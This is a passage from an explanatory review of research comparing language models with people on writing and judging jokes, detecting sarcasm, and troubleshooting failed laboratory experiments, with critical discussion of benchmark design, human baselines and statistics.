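The same distinction between typical and best matters in the Japanese game of oogiri. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* compares models with people who play it online. The researchers selected 200 prompts, half text and half images, from two oogiri sites. For each prompt, they took the human answers with the most votes, an average number and the fewest, and asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for one answer each.

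They also added two kinds of answer that shouldn't be funny, a serious reply by GPT-4.1 and a popular answer to some other prompt. Four native Japanese speakers rated every answer from 0 to 4. The models then rated the answers too, using the same instructions. The table gives the average ratings for funniness by people and by GPT-4.1:

| Answer | People's rating | GPT-4.1's rating |
|---|---|---|
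| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.79 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.1, serious | 0.98 | 1.40 |
| Human, for another prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 |

People rated all three models' answers between the average and the worst human answers, with Gemini close to average. The most popular human answers were rated far higher, but each had won against a field of at least ten entries, or at least 100 on one of the sites. The models had only one attempt, so the average human answer is a fairer comparison. The human answers also came from oogiri players rather than a random sample of the public, which may be why the models did worse here than in the meme study.

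The raters also scored each answer for five other qualities: novelty, clarity, relevance, intelligence and empathy, meaning how well people could relate to the answer. Empathy correlated most closely with funniness, and the models fell furthest behind the best human answers on empathy. One prompt asked for something to say while tearing up a coupon. A person's popular answer was that a funeral director shouldn't say "See you next time!" GPT-4.1 asked whether the coupon now had zero calories. The raters gave the person's answer 2.00 for funniness and GPT-4.1's 0.75.

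### Language models as judges of humour

A machine that writes a thousand jokes needs a way to find the good ones, and GPT-4.1 would often have chosen badly among the oogiri answers. It gave nearly the same average rating to the most and least popular human answers, and rated all three models' answers above both. People found answers that belonged to a different prompt the least funny of all, but GPT-4.1 gave these an average of 2.41 and Gemini gave them 3.29.

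The correlation between the models' and people's ratings of funniness was 0.17 for Gemini, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for Claude, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the ratings rise and fall together perfectly. The models' funniness ratings were most closely related to novelty, not empathy. That may explain why they gave high ratings to answers to the wrong prompt, which are unexpected. The models did correctly identify GPT-4.1's serious replies as not meant to be funny.

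Other research has found more agreement between models and people. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) ranked nine models on jokes they wrote for 700 prompts. The judges were two language models, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, and Llama was also one of the nine contestants. The judges compared jokes in pairs, picking the funnier one and identifying what made it work, such as wordplay or absurdity, and where the other failed. GPT-5 came first, winning 84% of its comparisons, while Llama ranked its own jokes eighth of the nine.

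Ajayi and Mitra then asked three people to judge 90 pairs of jokes, most of them closely matched. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among the three people was 0.416, and adding Llama raised it slightly to 0.432, so Llama agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other.

Method may partly explain the difference from the oogiri results. While developing their ranking, Ajayi and Mitra found that models rating jokes one at a time tended to give them all similar scores, much as GPT-4.1 did with oogiri. When choosing between two jokes, some models favoured longer ones or those by related models, so Ajayi and Mitra rejected judges with obvious faults of this kind. The language and the type of joke also differed.

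Low agreement among people limits what any judge can achieve. In a related paper, Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorGen*, asked three people to compare 60 pairs of jokes, and reported agreement on only 31.7% of the pairs. Three people choosing between two jokes by tossing coins would all agree 25% of the time. Llama matched the people's consensus on 58.3% of pairs. Ajayi and Mitra describe this as well above chance, but a coin would do at least as well about one time in eight. (If people could call a pair a tie, the chance level would be lower and Llama's result more impressive.)

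### Training on machine-written jokes

HumorGen is a small model that Ajayi and Mitra trained to write jokes. They had two larger models write 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, using six comic characters, including a cynic who attacks hypocrisy and an optimist who misreads bad news as good. Llama ranked the 24 jokes for each prompt, and they trained HumorGen on the top ten.

HumorGen came third out of 15 models on a test with 400 new prompts, ahead of the far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Llama was the judge again, so HumorGen may have learned to write jokes that Llama rates highly rather than jokes that people find funny. Qwen 2.5 72B produced a similar ranking as judge, but it isn't fully independent either, because a smaller Qwen model had written almost half of the training jokes.

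Ajayi and Mitra also trained HumorGen further on 998 jokes by the stand-up comedian Shaun Eli. The model's rating fell so far that the retrained version would be expected to beat the original in only about 8% of comparisons. They think this is because stand-up jokes depend on performance and lose their effect on the page. The judges may also have undervalued Eli's style, but only human raters could settle that.

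*lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, an entry in a contest for joke-writing systems, also writes many jokes and selects the best. It uses Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 to list associations with the subject, expand and refine the list, and merge the results into several jokes. It asks for less probable ideas, since a model's most likely answer is often one that everyone has heard. Its creators showed people pairs of jokes and collected votes on which they preferred. Voters could also say that both jokes were good or both bad, but the training ignored those votes, so a system trained this way learns which of two jokes is better but not whether either is good.

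### A machine doing stand-up

All of these tests use short written jokes, even when a comedian performs them. In *Not Human, Funnier*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead built an AI comedian for online stand-up shows. They first interviewed five people with experience of comedy, who stressed that comedians get material from their own identity. For example, a man who had taught in a kindergarten could joke about people expecting kindergarten teachers to be women. Huang and colleagues therefore had their system joke about being a machine.

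ZDNet Korea describes the show in another article written with AI tools. In one joke, the AI claims that three robot vacuum cleaners have dumped it, one of them by a text message that blamed its charging dock. Huang and colleagues also studied 50 videos of human stand-up and instructed the system to use the comedians' favourite techniques, especially irony and exaggeration. The system paused for four seconds after each punchline so that the audience could react. The 32 participants typed "H" to laugh and "A" to applaud during shows of seven to 12 minutes.

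The participants found this system funnier than an ordinary GPT model given simple instructions to host a talk show and tell jokes. According to ZDNet Korea, they complained that the ordinary model's jokes about things like supermarket shopping were old, and that it started the next joke before they had finished reading the last.

This experiment can't show whether machines are as funny as people, because it only compared two machines. A system could easily be funnier than a dull one and still be much less funny than a person. The experiment also can't show how much the better system's identity as a machine contributed, because that system had pauses and more detailed instructions on writing jokes too. If a human comedian were added, the audience couldn't judge blind, because the machine keeps mentioning that it is a computer.

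### What the tests leave out

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published blind test of that year's leading models against professional comedy writers. The tests against professionals used ChatGPT 3.5 and a 2024 version of Witscript, and the oogiri study used models from 2025. Newer models are probably better. In Ajayi and Mitra's ranking, GPT-5's rating implies it would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the oogiri models, in roughly 75% to 84% of comparisons. But language models judged that ranking, and the jokes were in English, so it is only weak evidence of how GPT-5 would do with a Japanese audience, or against a professional in any language.

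Short jokes also don't test everything that comedians do. In an hour-long show, a comedian has to keep the audience interested, and can return to an early joke once everyone has forgotten it. The AI comedian's shows lasted 12 minutes at most. It also paused for four seconds whether the audience loved a joke or hated it, whereas the comedian who performed Witscript's jokes could start the next joke as the laughter died down.

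Gorenz and Schwarz cite an experiment in which people found the same written jokes funnier when they believed that the comedian Chris Rock had told them. Blind tests remove the performer's influence to compare the writing fairly, but paying audiences usually know who is performing.

Much everyday humour also happens between people who know each other. A remark about a friend's cooking may be hilarious to four people who were at the same dinner and mean nothing to anyone else. Tests in which every writer gets the same prompt and strangers rate the answers leave out this kind of joke. A model with access to years of a family's messages might make such jokes well or very badly, and existing studies give little indication of which is more likely.

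A funny person needs more than a few jokes, because even jokes that strangers rate highly stop being funny when repeated too often. Jentzsch and Kersting repeatedly asked ChatGPT for jokes in 2023, and Ajayi and Mitra report that 90% of its 1,008 jokes came from 25 templates. Gorenz and Schwarz blame the vague request to tell a joke, and got better results with specific prompts. But 20 answers to a prompt are too few to show whether a model would start repeating itself after several hundred.

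## Recognising sarcasm

Sarcasm is often funny, but recognising it differs from judging a joke because the hearer can be wrong about what the speaker meant. Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, look for a mismatch between what the words express and how people would normally feel about the situation. They score both from −1 for very negative to 1 for very positive. If someone says "lovely weather" in a downpour, the words score above zero and the situation below it. But a person who loves rain would produce the same mismatch, and so would a guest who politely praises a bad meal. Inoshita and Mizuno therefore also estimate the speaker's intention. Unlike the polite guest, a sarcastic speaker usually expects the hearer to realise that the words are insincere.

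The words alone often don't show whether a remark is sarcastic. "You've really outdone yourself this time" is probably praise if a friend has just cooked a five-course dinner, and probably sarcasm if the friend has burnt the toast. If a six-year-old burnt it on their first try, the speaker may well be sincere, and a hearer would listen to the tone of voice to find out. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* about "Yeah, right", which can express agreement or contempt.

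Machines were bad at recognising sarcasm in 2015. In *Why Can't Robots Understand Sarcasm?*, an article in *The Atlantic*, Zawacki (2015) recalls telling Apple's voice assistant Siri, in a deadpan voice, that it was brilliant after it fumbled a song request. Siri replied, "Aw, shucks." One researcher had already built a program that found sarcasm in tweets and Amazon reviews by learning patterns in the text, but it couldn't banter. Missy Cummings, who studied how people interact with machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Zawacki that people often convey sarcasm through their tone or facial expression rather than their words. She thought that machines capable of sarcasm, irony or any nuanced emotion were "20 years, at least" away, which would mean 2035 or later.

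### Who decides what is sarcastic

To test a machine, researchers need many remarks that they know to be sarcastic or sincere. Some rely on tags that writers add, such as the "/s" with which Reddit users often end a sarcastic comment. *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm* (Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli, 2017) presents 1.3 million comments tagged this way, among 533 million by people who knew the convention. Other researchers search Twitter for hashtags such as #sarcasm, or ask readers to judge. For iSarcasmEval, a collection of tweets, the people who wrote the tweets said which were sarcastic. According to *CS-UM6P at SemEval-2022 Task 6* (2022), an entry in a competition that used these tweets, the collection also includes a sincere version of each sarcastic tweet.

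Many sarcastic comments have no tag. Khodak and colleagues checked 500 untagged comments and found that 2% were clearly sarcastic. Only 0.25% of all the comments have the tag, so the collection probably contains about eight times as many sarcastic comments without it as with it. Writers also tend to leave out the tag when they think the sarcasm is obvious, so the tagged comments are likely to include an unusual number that the writer feared strangers would misread.

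The choice of labels limits how well a machine can score. Suppose readers recognise what authors meant 80% of the time. A model that interprets remarks exactly as one of these readers does will score 80% against the authors' labels. If researchers took the labels from the readers instead, the same model would score higher, but the authors' own labels would be marked wrong about a fifth of the time.

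However, several readers together can do better than one, so a score of 80% isn't a hard ceiling. Khodak and colleagues showed five people pairs of replies to the same Reddit thread and asked which reply was sarcastic. On threads from all forums, the five averaged 81.6%, but their majority vote was right 92% of the time. On political threads, they averaged 83%, but the vote was right only 85% of the time. It would have been right about 96% of the time if their mistakes had been independent, so they probably misjudged many of the same political comments. Some of those comments may not contain enough information for any reader to judge them correctly.

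### Political arguments on Reddit

The political threads have become a standard test. In *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025), Gole and Miranskyy fine-tuned Llama-2-13b, a fairly small model that Meta released in July 2023, on thousands of these replies. It then classified 83.5% of 3,406 new replies correctly. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, without this training, got 70%. Gole and Miranskyy describe Llama's result as comparable to average human performance, which was 83% for the five people.

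But the people and the models had different tasks. The people knew that exactly one reply in each pair was sarcastic, while the models saw one reply at a time and had to answer yes or no. Choosing from a pair is easier. To estimate how much easier, imagine that each reply sounds sarcastic to some degree, and that the degrees follow two bell curves of equal width, one for sarcastic replies and one for sincere ones. If the centres of the curves are *d* standard deviations apart, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, the best possible scores are:

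Accuracy on pairs = Φ(*d* ÷ √2)

Accuracy on single replies = Φ(*d* ÷ 2)

People who get 83% of pairs right have a *d* of about 1.35 and would get about 75% of single replies right. Llama got 83.5% of single replies right, which implies a *d* of about 1.95 and a score of about 92% on pairs. This conversion is rough, but it suggests that the fine-tuned model was better than the average of these five people at spotting which political comments Reddit users had tagged as sarcastic.

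GPT-4 may also have been closer to the people than its 70% suggests. Its F1 score was 0.75. On a test where half the replies are sarcastic, those two figures imply that it caught about 90% of the sarcastic replies but also flagged about half of the sincere ones. By the same conversion, it would choose correctly from about 82% of pairs, where its tendency to label too many replies sarcastic would not lower its score.

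A high score on this test doesn't require much understanding, though. A simple program by Khodak and colleagues counted words and pairs of words, ignored the rest of the thread, and still picked the sarcastic reply in 76.5% of pairs of political replies. Words like "obviously", "clearly" and "totally" pointed to sarcasm, while "lol" and smileys pointed to sincerity. Llama could have learned the same cues from its training examples. Its score is also the best from 216 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2, so it may slightly overstate the model's ability.

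### Why other studies look worse

Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2024) got less encouraging results in *SarcasmBench*, which tested 11 language models on six collections of posts. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with an average F1 of 0.645, or 0.675 when given two labelled examples. IBM's online article *AI understands you?* similarly reports that F1 scores in research led by Yazhou Zhang rarely exceeded 65% when averaged across collections.

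The scores behind these averages vary widely. Without examples, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.82 on tweets that Zhang and colleagues took from a collection labelled by hashtag, but only 0.40 on iSarcasmEval, where the people who wrote the tweets labelled them. Perhaps GPT-4 Turbo mainly recognised the kind of sarcasm that people mark with a hashtag. Another explanation for the low score is that only 38 of the 299 test tweets from iSarcasmEval were sarcastic.

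GPT-4 Turbo's F1 on these tweets rose to 0.52 when it was given two examples. The published percentages work out to 34 of the 38 sarcastic tweets caught and 58 of the 261 sincere tweets wrongly flagged, which is fairly good. The false alarms outnumber the correct detections only because sincere tweets are so common. If half of the tweets had been sarcastic and the model's error rate on each kind had stayed the same, its F1 would have been about 0.85.

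Zhang and colleagues concluded that language models were still worse at detecting sarcasm than smaller systems trained on each collection, although they do not seem to have calculated F1 the same way for both. They did not test any people, so we can't conclude from an F1 of 0.65 that the models were worse than human readers, who might have found the same tweets just as confusing.

In *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis* (*Scientific Reports*), Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025) asked 33 people, most of them academics with PhDs, to rate how sarcastic 25 sentences were on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven language models, one of them with two different sets of instructions, rated the same sentences in August 2024. On a scale from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, agreement within each group was 0.25. It was 0.95 in both groups when they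 rated how positive or negative other sentences were.

This is a tie in agreement, not accuracy, because the sentences had no official answers. They also came without context. Bojić and colleagues intended "You've really outdone yourself this time" as extremely sarcastic, but nobody can tell whether it is without knowing what happened. Some models' ratings also varied from one session to the next. GPT-4 rated the same sentences on three consecutive evenings, and its consistency was only 0.30, where 1 would mean identical ratings.

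The three studies seem to conflict mainly because they measured different things:

| Study | Question | Source of the right answer | Result for GPT-4 or all models | Result for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gole and Miranskyy | Is this reply to a thread sarcastic? (Half are.) | The author's "/s" tag | 70% accuracy | 83%, on an easier task |
| Zhang and colleagues | Is this post sarcastic? (Between 14% and about 50% are.) | Hashtags, readers or authors | 0.645 average F1 | Not tested |
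| Bojić and colleagues | How sarcastic is this sentence? | None | 0.25 agreement | 0.25 agreement |

None of these studies shows that people are clearly better than models at deciding whether a short text is sarcastic. They are also all out of date, since they tested models from 2023 and 2024.

### Types of sarcasm, pictures and voices

People had a much clearer lead at naming the type of sarcasm. *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) used 690 short scenes, mostly from sitcoms, about half of them containing sarcasm. Four people sorted the sarcastic lines into seven types, including "deadpan", "self-deprecating" and "brooding" (resentment disguised as politeness). A fifth person then labelled everything independently to provide a human baseline.

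The fifth person scored an F1 of 0.67, averaged so that rare categories counted as much as common ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5, scored 0.37. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, identified 50% of deadpan lines, close to the fifth person's 55%. But it recognised only 35% of self-deprecating lines, against the person's 87%, and 9% of brooding ones, against 39%. It also mistook a third of the sincere lines for sarcasm. In one scene, a character who has caught a friend lying asks about a walk down "Liars' Lane", and every model mistook his teasing for obnoxious sarcasm.

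Part of this gap probably reflects training in an unusual classification. The fifth person had studied the same definitions as the other four, and a listener can understand a resentful remark perfectly well without knowing whether to call it "brooding" or "polite". The false alarms are harder to excuse, as the fifth person recognised 95% of the sincere lines. (When Claude reasoned step by step it recognised 91% of them, but then it missed more of the sarcasm.)

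Gao and colleagues think the subtlest types of sarcasm depend on tone of voice and relationships, which a transcript leaves out. Pictures can supply some of what is missing. *Commander-GPT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tweet claiming that a Pennsylvania welcome centre is "hopping today", which sounds sincere until one sees the photograph of a nearly empty car park. In the paper's system, a GPT-4 model chooses among smaller programs that can describe the picture, read any writing in it or identify facial expressions, and another model uses the results to decide whether the tweet is sarcastic. The system's best F1 was 0.83 on one set of tweets with pictures and 0.73 on an earlier version of that set, but neither has a human baseline.

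IBM describes a University of Groningen system that detects sarcasm in speech using both words and sound. It achieved an F1 of 81% on sitcom clips, but sitcom actors exaggerate and the clips may include a laugh track. Xiyuan Gao, one of its creators, warned that no single F1 score shows that a detector is ready for use, because it must also cope with different speaking styles and its own uncertainty. A Scottish company considering an AI telephone service worried about sarcasm because its customers are very sarcastic and droll. The consultant designing the service looked for a way to detect it but did not find one.

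Models also have trouble with varieties of English that are rare in their training data. IBM reports a 2025 study in which leading models did considerably worse on Indian English than on British or Australian English. A good overall score in English can therefore hide poor performance for hundreds of millions of speakers. Local knowledge matters for people too. *Nek Minit* (2025), a study of how well models explain sarcasm, used reference explanations written by an Australian and an Indian researcher, each for texts from their own country. It also let models answer that they needed more context. Most tests require a yes or no, even when a sensible person would ask what had happened beforehand.

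### Newer models

The most recent study, *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026), tested 59 models on 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research. The models sorted the posts into five categories, including sarcasm. The best inexpensive models chose the official category for about 97% to 99% of the posts, far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT. But small models that people can run on their own computers still had trouble with sarcasm. Llama 3.2 3B, a 2024 model, chose the official category for only 4% of the posts that Haman classed as hard sarcasm.

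However, the 99% figure covers all five categories and the posts were unusually clear, so it doesn't mean that a model understands 99% of sarcasm. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and Haman kept a post only if those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label. This removed the ambiguous posts, which are the ones people argue about. Haman checked the final labels himself, but did not measure how well other people would do.

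Nobody seems to have published a comparison between people and the leading models of 2026 on sarcasm. Those models are probably at least as good as ordinary readers at spotting sarcasm in short English posts, because models from 2023 were already close and the best newer ones have improved. But this inference rests on weak tests, and there is much less reason to be confident that the models would match people at recognising sarcasm in a phone call, for example from a Scottish customer with a dry sense of humour.

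### Being sarcastic

Few researchers have measured how well machines produce sarcasm. Gao and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100 sarcastic remarks from simple instructions, and another 100 from instructions that specified details such as the emotion and how shocking the remark should be. One person judged whether each remark was the right type of sarcasm, and more of those written from the detailed instructions were. The experiment included no remarks written by people, so it can't show whether Claude's were as good.

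Haman's posts provide slightly better evidence that models can write recognisable sarcasm, since a person and three models agreed on the labels. But writing a post doesn't require timing or judging whether the listener is in the mood. Some people would prefer machines not to try sarcasm. The roboticist Sebastian Thrun told Zawacki that he wanted a robot to be pragmatic and reliable, like his dishwasher.

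## Troubleshooting failed laboratory experiments

A scientist who thinks they know why an experiment failed can usually check by fixing the suspected fault and running the experiment again. It is harder to settle whether a remark was sarcastic. Troubleshooting involves five steps: noticing the failure, listing possible causes, choosing the test that best distinguishes between them, making a repair, and checking that the repair worked.

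The third step is easy to do badly. Suppose a loaf of bread hasn't risen, and the baker thinks there is a 50% chance the yeast was dead, a 40% chance the kitchen was too cold and a 10% chance there was too much salt. Baking another loaf with new yeast, less salt and the heating on would probably produce good bread, but it wouldn't show what had gone wrong. Stirring some of the old yeast into warm sugar water is quicker and more informative. If the mixture doesn't froth, the yeast was dead. If it does, only the other two causes remain, and the chance that the kitchen was too cold rises to 80% (0.4 ÷ 0.5). In a laboratory, where repeating an experiment can take weeks, a well-chosen test saves much more time.

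Researchers mostly test language models with written questions, which leave out several of these steps. A typical question describes what went wrong and asks for the cause or a fix. The model doesn't have to notice the problem, and it can't run tests or check whether its fix works.

Troubleshooting also depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that written procedures leave out. A recipe may say to knead dough until it is smooth, but bakers learn how smooth by handling a lot of dough. Language models learn mainly from text, so one would expect tacit knowledge to be their weakest area. Written tests can measure only part of this knowledge, because an expert has to be able to put the answer into words before anyone can mark it.

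### Experts and models on unpublished protocols

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) introduced TroubleshootingBench, a test of troubleshooting failed biology experiments. Scientists with PhDs in biology wrote out 52 protocols (step-by-step instructions for experiments) that they had used themselves. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps so that a model could not recall it or look it up. They then wrote three questions for each protocol, each introducing a realistic mistake and describing the resulting failure. The test-taker has to identify and correct the mistake in a short written answer.

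Twelve other experts with PhDs took the test, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. In August 2025, every model that OpenAI tested scored lower, including the best, OpenAI's own o3. But only two or three of the 12 experts would have reached that score, so a model could fall short of it and still beat most of them.

OpenAI ran three other troubleshooting tests at the same time:

| Test | Format | Human baseline | Models in August 2025 |
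|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple choice, with images | Average person tested: 40% | All higher |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 80th-percentile expert: 63% | All higher |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | Consensus of experts: 80% | None higher |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Short answers | Median expert: 42% | All lower |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Short answers | Consensus of experts: 54% | All lower |
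| TroubleshootingBench | Short answers | 80th-percentile expert: 36.4% | All lower |

The models beat the scores of individual people on both multiple-choice tests, but not on either test that required short answers. Multiple-choice questions may be easier for them because they only have to pick the right answer, not think of it. Unfamiliar procedures can't be the whole problem, since ProtocolQA uses well-known published protocols with glaring errors. The tests also differed in their questions and human participants, so the format may not fully explain the pattern.

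OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities.

OpenAI says GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on TroubleshootingBench, but that comparison doesn't show whether either model beat the experts. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classed three new models as "High" in biological and chemical capability. A year earlier, OpenAI had found that gpt-oss-120b fell short of that level, partly because it was not good enough at correcting complex protocols. The classification covers much more than troubleshooting, so it doesn't establish that any model has passed 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. The scores from August 2025 are too old to show that current models still fall short of experts, and newer tests in chemistry suggest that any remaining gap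 is small.

### Misreading the evidence

One of those tests is *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Most of its 756 questions are about organic synthesis (making carbon-based compounds), and the rest are about materials science. Each question includes evidence from a real laboratory, such as a photograph or an instrument reading, and asks what is happening, what caused it or what to do next. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked each answer from 0 to 3 using criteria that experts wrote for that question.

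Five people with PhD-level training and five undergraduates answered 100 of the questions on organic synthesis. The PhD group earned an average of 45.9% of the available marks, and the undergraduates earned 31.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.7% and GPT-5.5 earned 43.5%. All eight models scored below the PhD average, and seven scored above the undergraduate average.

The PhD group had only five people, so its two-point lead is too small to show that they were better than Claude. The best models have also improved since. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra, released in September, as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. The best current models may well beat this PhD group on these questions.

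The marking adds some uncertainty. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both took the test and marked it. Li and colleagues had experts re-mark a sample of Claude's answers, and the experts' average marks were within 1.4 percentage points of the models' in every category. But the experts re-marked only Claude's answers, so the models may still have been biased for or against the way people write.

Experts also examined why the three best models lost marks. In 40.0% of cases, the model had misread the evidence or overlooked the important part of it. For example, one question showed the result of a standard method for separating the components of a mixture. The model's answer was that the chemist had used too much of the sample, but the actual problem was an unsuitable solvent.

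In another 35.8% of cases, the model's explanation or recommendation conflicted with the situation. For example, the experts wanted to analyse a representative portion of a mixture of solid and liquid, but the model proposed removing the solid and analysing only the clear liquid, which is a sensible way to prepare many other samples. A further 7.3% of errors came from applying a common laboratory rule where it didn't apply.

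Li and colleagues tested whether the models were using the images by replacing them with images from other questions. The average score of the eight models fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. The models were clearly using the images, but they still got about half their usual score with the wrong ones, probably by relying on the written background and general knowledge of chemistry. An answer can therefore sound well informed, and even earn some credit, while having little to do with the experiment.

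### Knowing what usually works

Scientists often adapt a published protocol to their own experiment, and a change to one step can cause trouble several steps later. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on changes that scientists had actually made. The researchers work for Benchling, which makes laboratory software, and they created 149 tasks by comparing published protocols with versions that users had adapted. Of these tasks, 29 were mainly about troubleshooting, while others involved checking a plan for problems or interpreting a result.

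Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the marks, and eight other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Sivakumar and colleagues looked informally at the failures and concluded that models were relatively good at working out what experimental evidence implied, but worse at tasks that required tacit knowledge, such as an expert's sense of which explanation was most likely or which of several workable approaches was best.

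In LabOPBench, by contrast, misreading the evidence was the most common error. The difference may arise because the evidence in LabOPBench often consists of images, while each task in BenchBench-Protocol consists of a scientist's written question and a protocol. The models may reason well about an observation that someone has already put into words, and less well when they have to make the observation themselves.

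No experts took the test, so we can't tell how close 59.2% is to human performance. The marking criteria also reflect what one scientist did, so a model could lose marks for suggesting a different change that would have worked. At least two reviewers with PhDs and laboratory experience checked each task, which should have made this less common.

Each model attempted every task ten times. Taking the best of Opus 5's ten answers to each task would raise its score to about 75%. But a scientist would have to recognise the best answer to benefit from this, and a scientist who can reliably do that may not need much help.

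### Making the same mistake repeatedly

Asking a model the same question several times helps correct occasional mistakes, but not those it makes nearly every time. In *Operon-S1*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that many troubleshooting errors are of the second kind. They tested an AI agent, a system in which a language model uses tools and works through many steps by itself. The agent read a protocol and a description of a failure, then had to identify the faulty step and how to fix it.

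The agent answered 62 such questions about 17 times each, under several setups, and got 780 of 1,060 answers right, or 74%. Fourteen of the questions accounted for 191 of the 280 wrong answers. If each question had the same number of attempts, the agent was wrong about 80% of the time on those 14 questions and 11% of the time on the other 48. Taking the most common of several answers would correct most of the errors on the 48 easier questions but would rarely help with the 14 hard ones.

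In many wrong answers, agents blamed something conspicuous but normal, or identified the wrong step. In others, they made only partial use of the most useful evidence available, the experiment's controls. These are comparison samples that show whether each part of a procedure worked. If a control sample went through the suspect step and came out as expected, that step is probably not to blame.

Hou and colleagues tried to reduce these errors by having a second model check the agent's answers. The checks included whether the answer named a specific change, whether the faulty step matched the protocol's text, and whether the change would explain the failure. On 62 new questions, the agent got 51 right with these additions and 47 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a larger set of runs with the same second model, the improvement was only about one percentage point.

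The agent scored 74%, much higher than the 42% median for the experts OpenAI tested on ProtocolQA in 2025. However, Hou and colleagues tested their agent, which could use tools, on a successor to ProtocolQA, and they report no human scores. The result suggests that models have overtaken individual experts at this kind of question, but confirming this would require people to take the same test.

### Finding a fault and repairing it

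A model may recognise that a protocol is faulty without being able to correct it. In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each of 2,000 protocols and asked models to name the type of error and rewrite the protocol. The table shows how often two leading models named the right type and their average repair score, with 100 points for a complete repair and 50 for a partly correct one.

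| Planted error | Claude Opus 5: right type | Claude Opus 5: repair | GPT-5.6 Sol: right type | GPT-5.6 Sol: repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 78.4% | 38.9 | 79.6% | 39.0 |
| Vague instruction | 47.4% | 25.3 | 48.2% | 26.8 |
| Wrong setting or material | 79.4% | 61.2 | 72.6% | 52.6 |
| Contradiction between steps | 54.4% | 56.2 | 48.4% | 55.3 |

Both models could usually tell that a step was missing, but they were much worse at restoring it. Vague instructions were the hardest to repair, though some of the marks the models lost on them may be unfair. If the original protocol gives an exact amount of a liquid and the altered version replaces this with "an appropriate amount", the reader may have no way to recover the figure. A sensible scientist would ask whoever wrote the protocol. The researchers designed their own repair system, also called LabCompiler, to leave such questions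 to a person when there isn't enough evidence to answer them.

LabCompiler uses another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It first worked through 400 protocols with planted errors and saved notes on what it had learned. The researchers then tested it on 259 protocols by student teams in iGEM, a biology competition. Experts had found and corrected real errors in these protocols. DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone identified the right type of error 43.6% of the time, compared with 54.4% for LabCompiler without its notes and 76.8% with them. The notes also raised LabCompiler's repair score from 45.8 to 55.5.

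These gains suggest that some of what people learn from experience can be written down and passed to a model. But the notes helped the model much more with naming errors than with repairing them. The study had no human baseline, and nobody ran the repaired protocols to see whether they worked.

### Written answers and laboratory work

None of these tests lets a model investigate a failure as a scientist would. Each LabOPBench question covers one moment in an experiment, and the model isn't shown what would have happened if someone had followed its advice. BenchBench-Protocol allows a single reply, which leaves no room for follow-up questions about which instruments are available or what the scientist has already tried. These restrictions could understate models' ability, because a good troubleshooter asks questions, or overstate it, because a plausible repair may earn marks even if it would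 fail in practice.

A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether access to language models helped 153 novices do laboratory work. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

These percentages correspond to four of 77 people and five of 76. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to six points in favour of the language-model group. Access to a model could have done anything from cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters to nearly tripling it. If access doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

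The trial is still good evidence against a very large effect. If access to a model had enabled a quarter of novices to finish, around 19 people in that group should have succeeded, but only four did. The models dated from mid-2025, when models were already beating the average person tested on multiple-choice questions about virology troubleshooting. Despite high scores on written tests, they evidently did not help enough for most beginners to complete the work.

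This may be because beginners don't notice that something has gone wrong until much later, leave out the detail that would have revealed the cause, or understand the advice but carry it out badly. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details or interpreting photographs of an experiment, but a trial of mid-2025 models can't show how much difference that would make.

The trial also cannot show whether a model troubleshoots worse than a person, because both groups were novices and neither could consult an expert. A third group with an experienced scientist on the phone would have provided a human baseline. If most of that group had also failed, the main obstacle would have been the novices' lack of practical skill rather than the quality of the models' advice.

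## Troubleshooting software, computer systems and equipment

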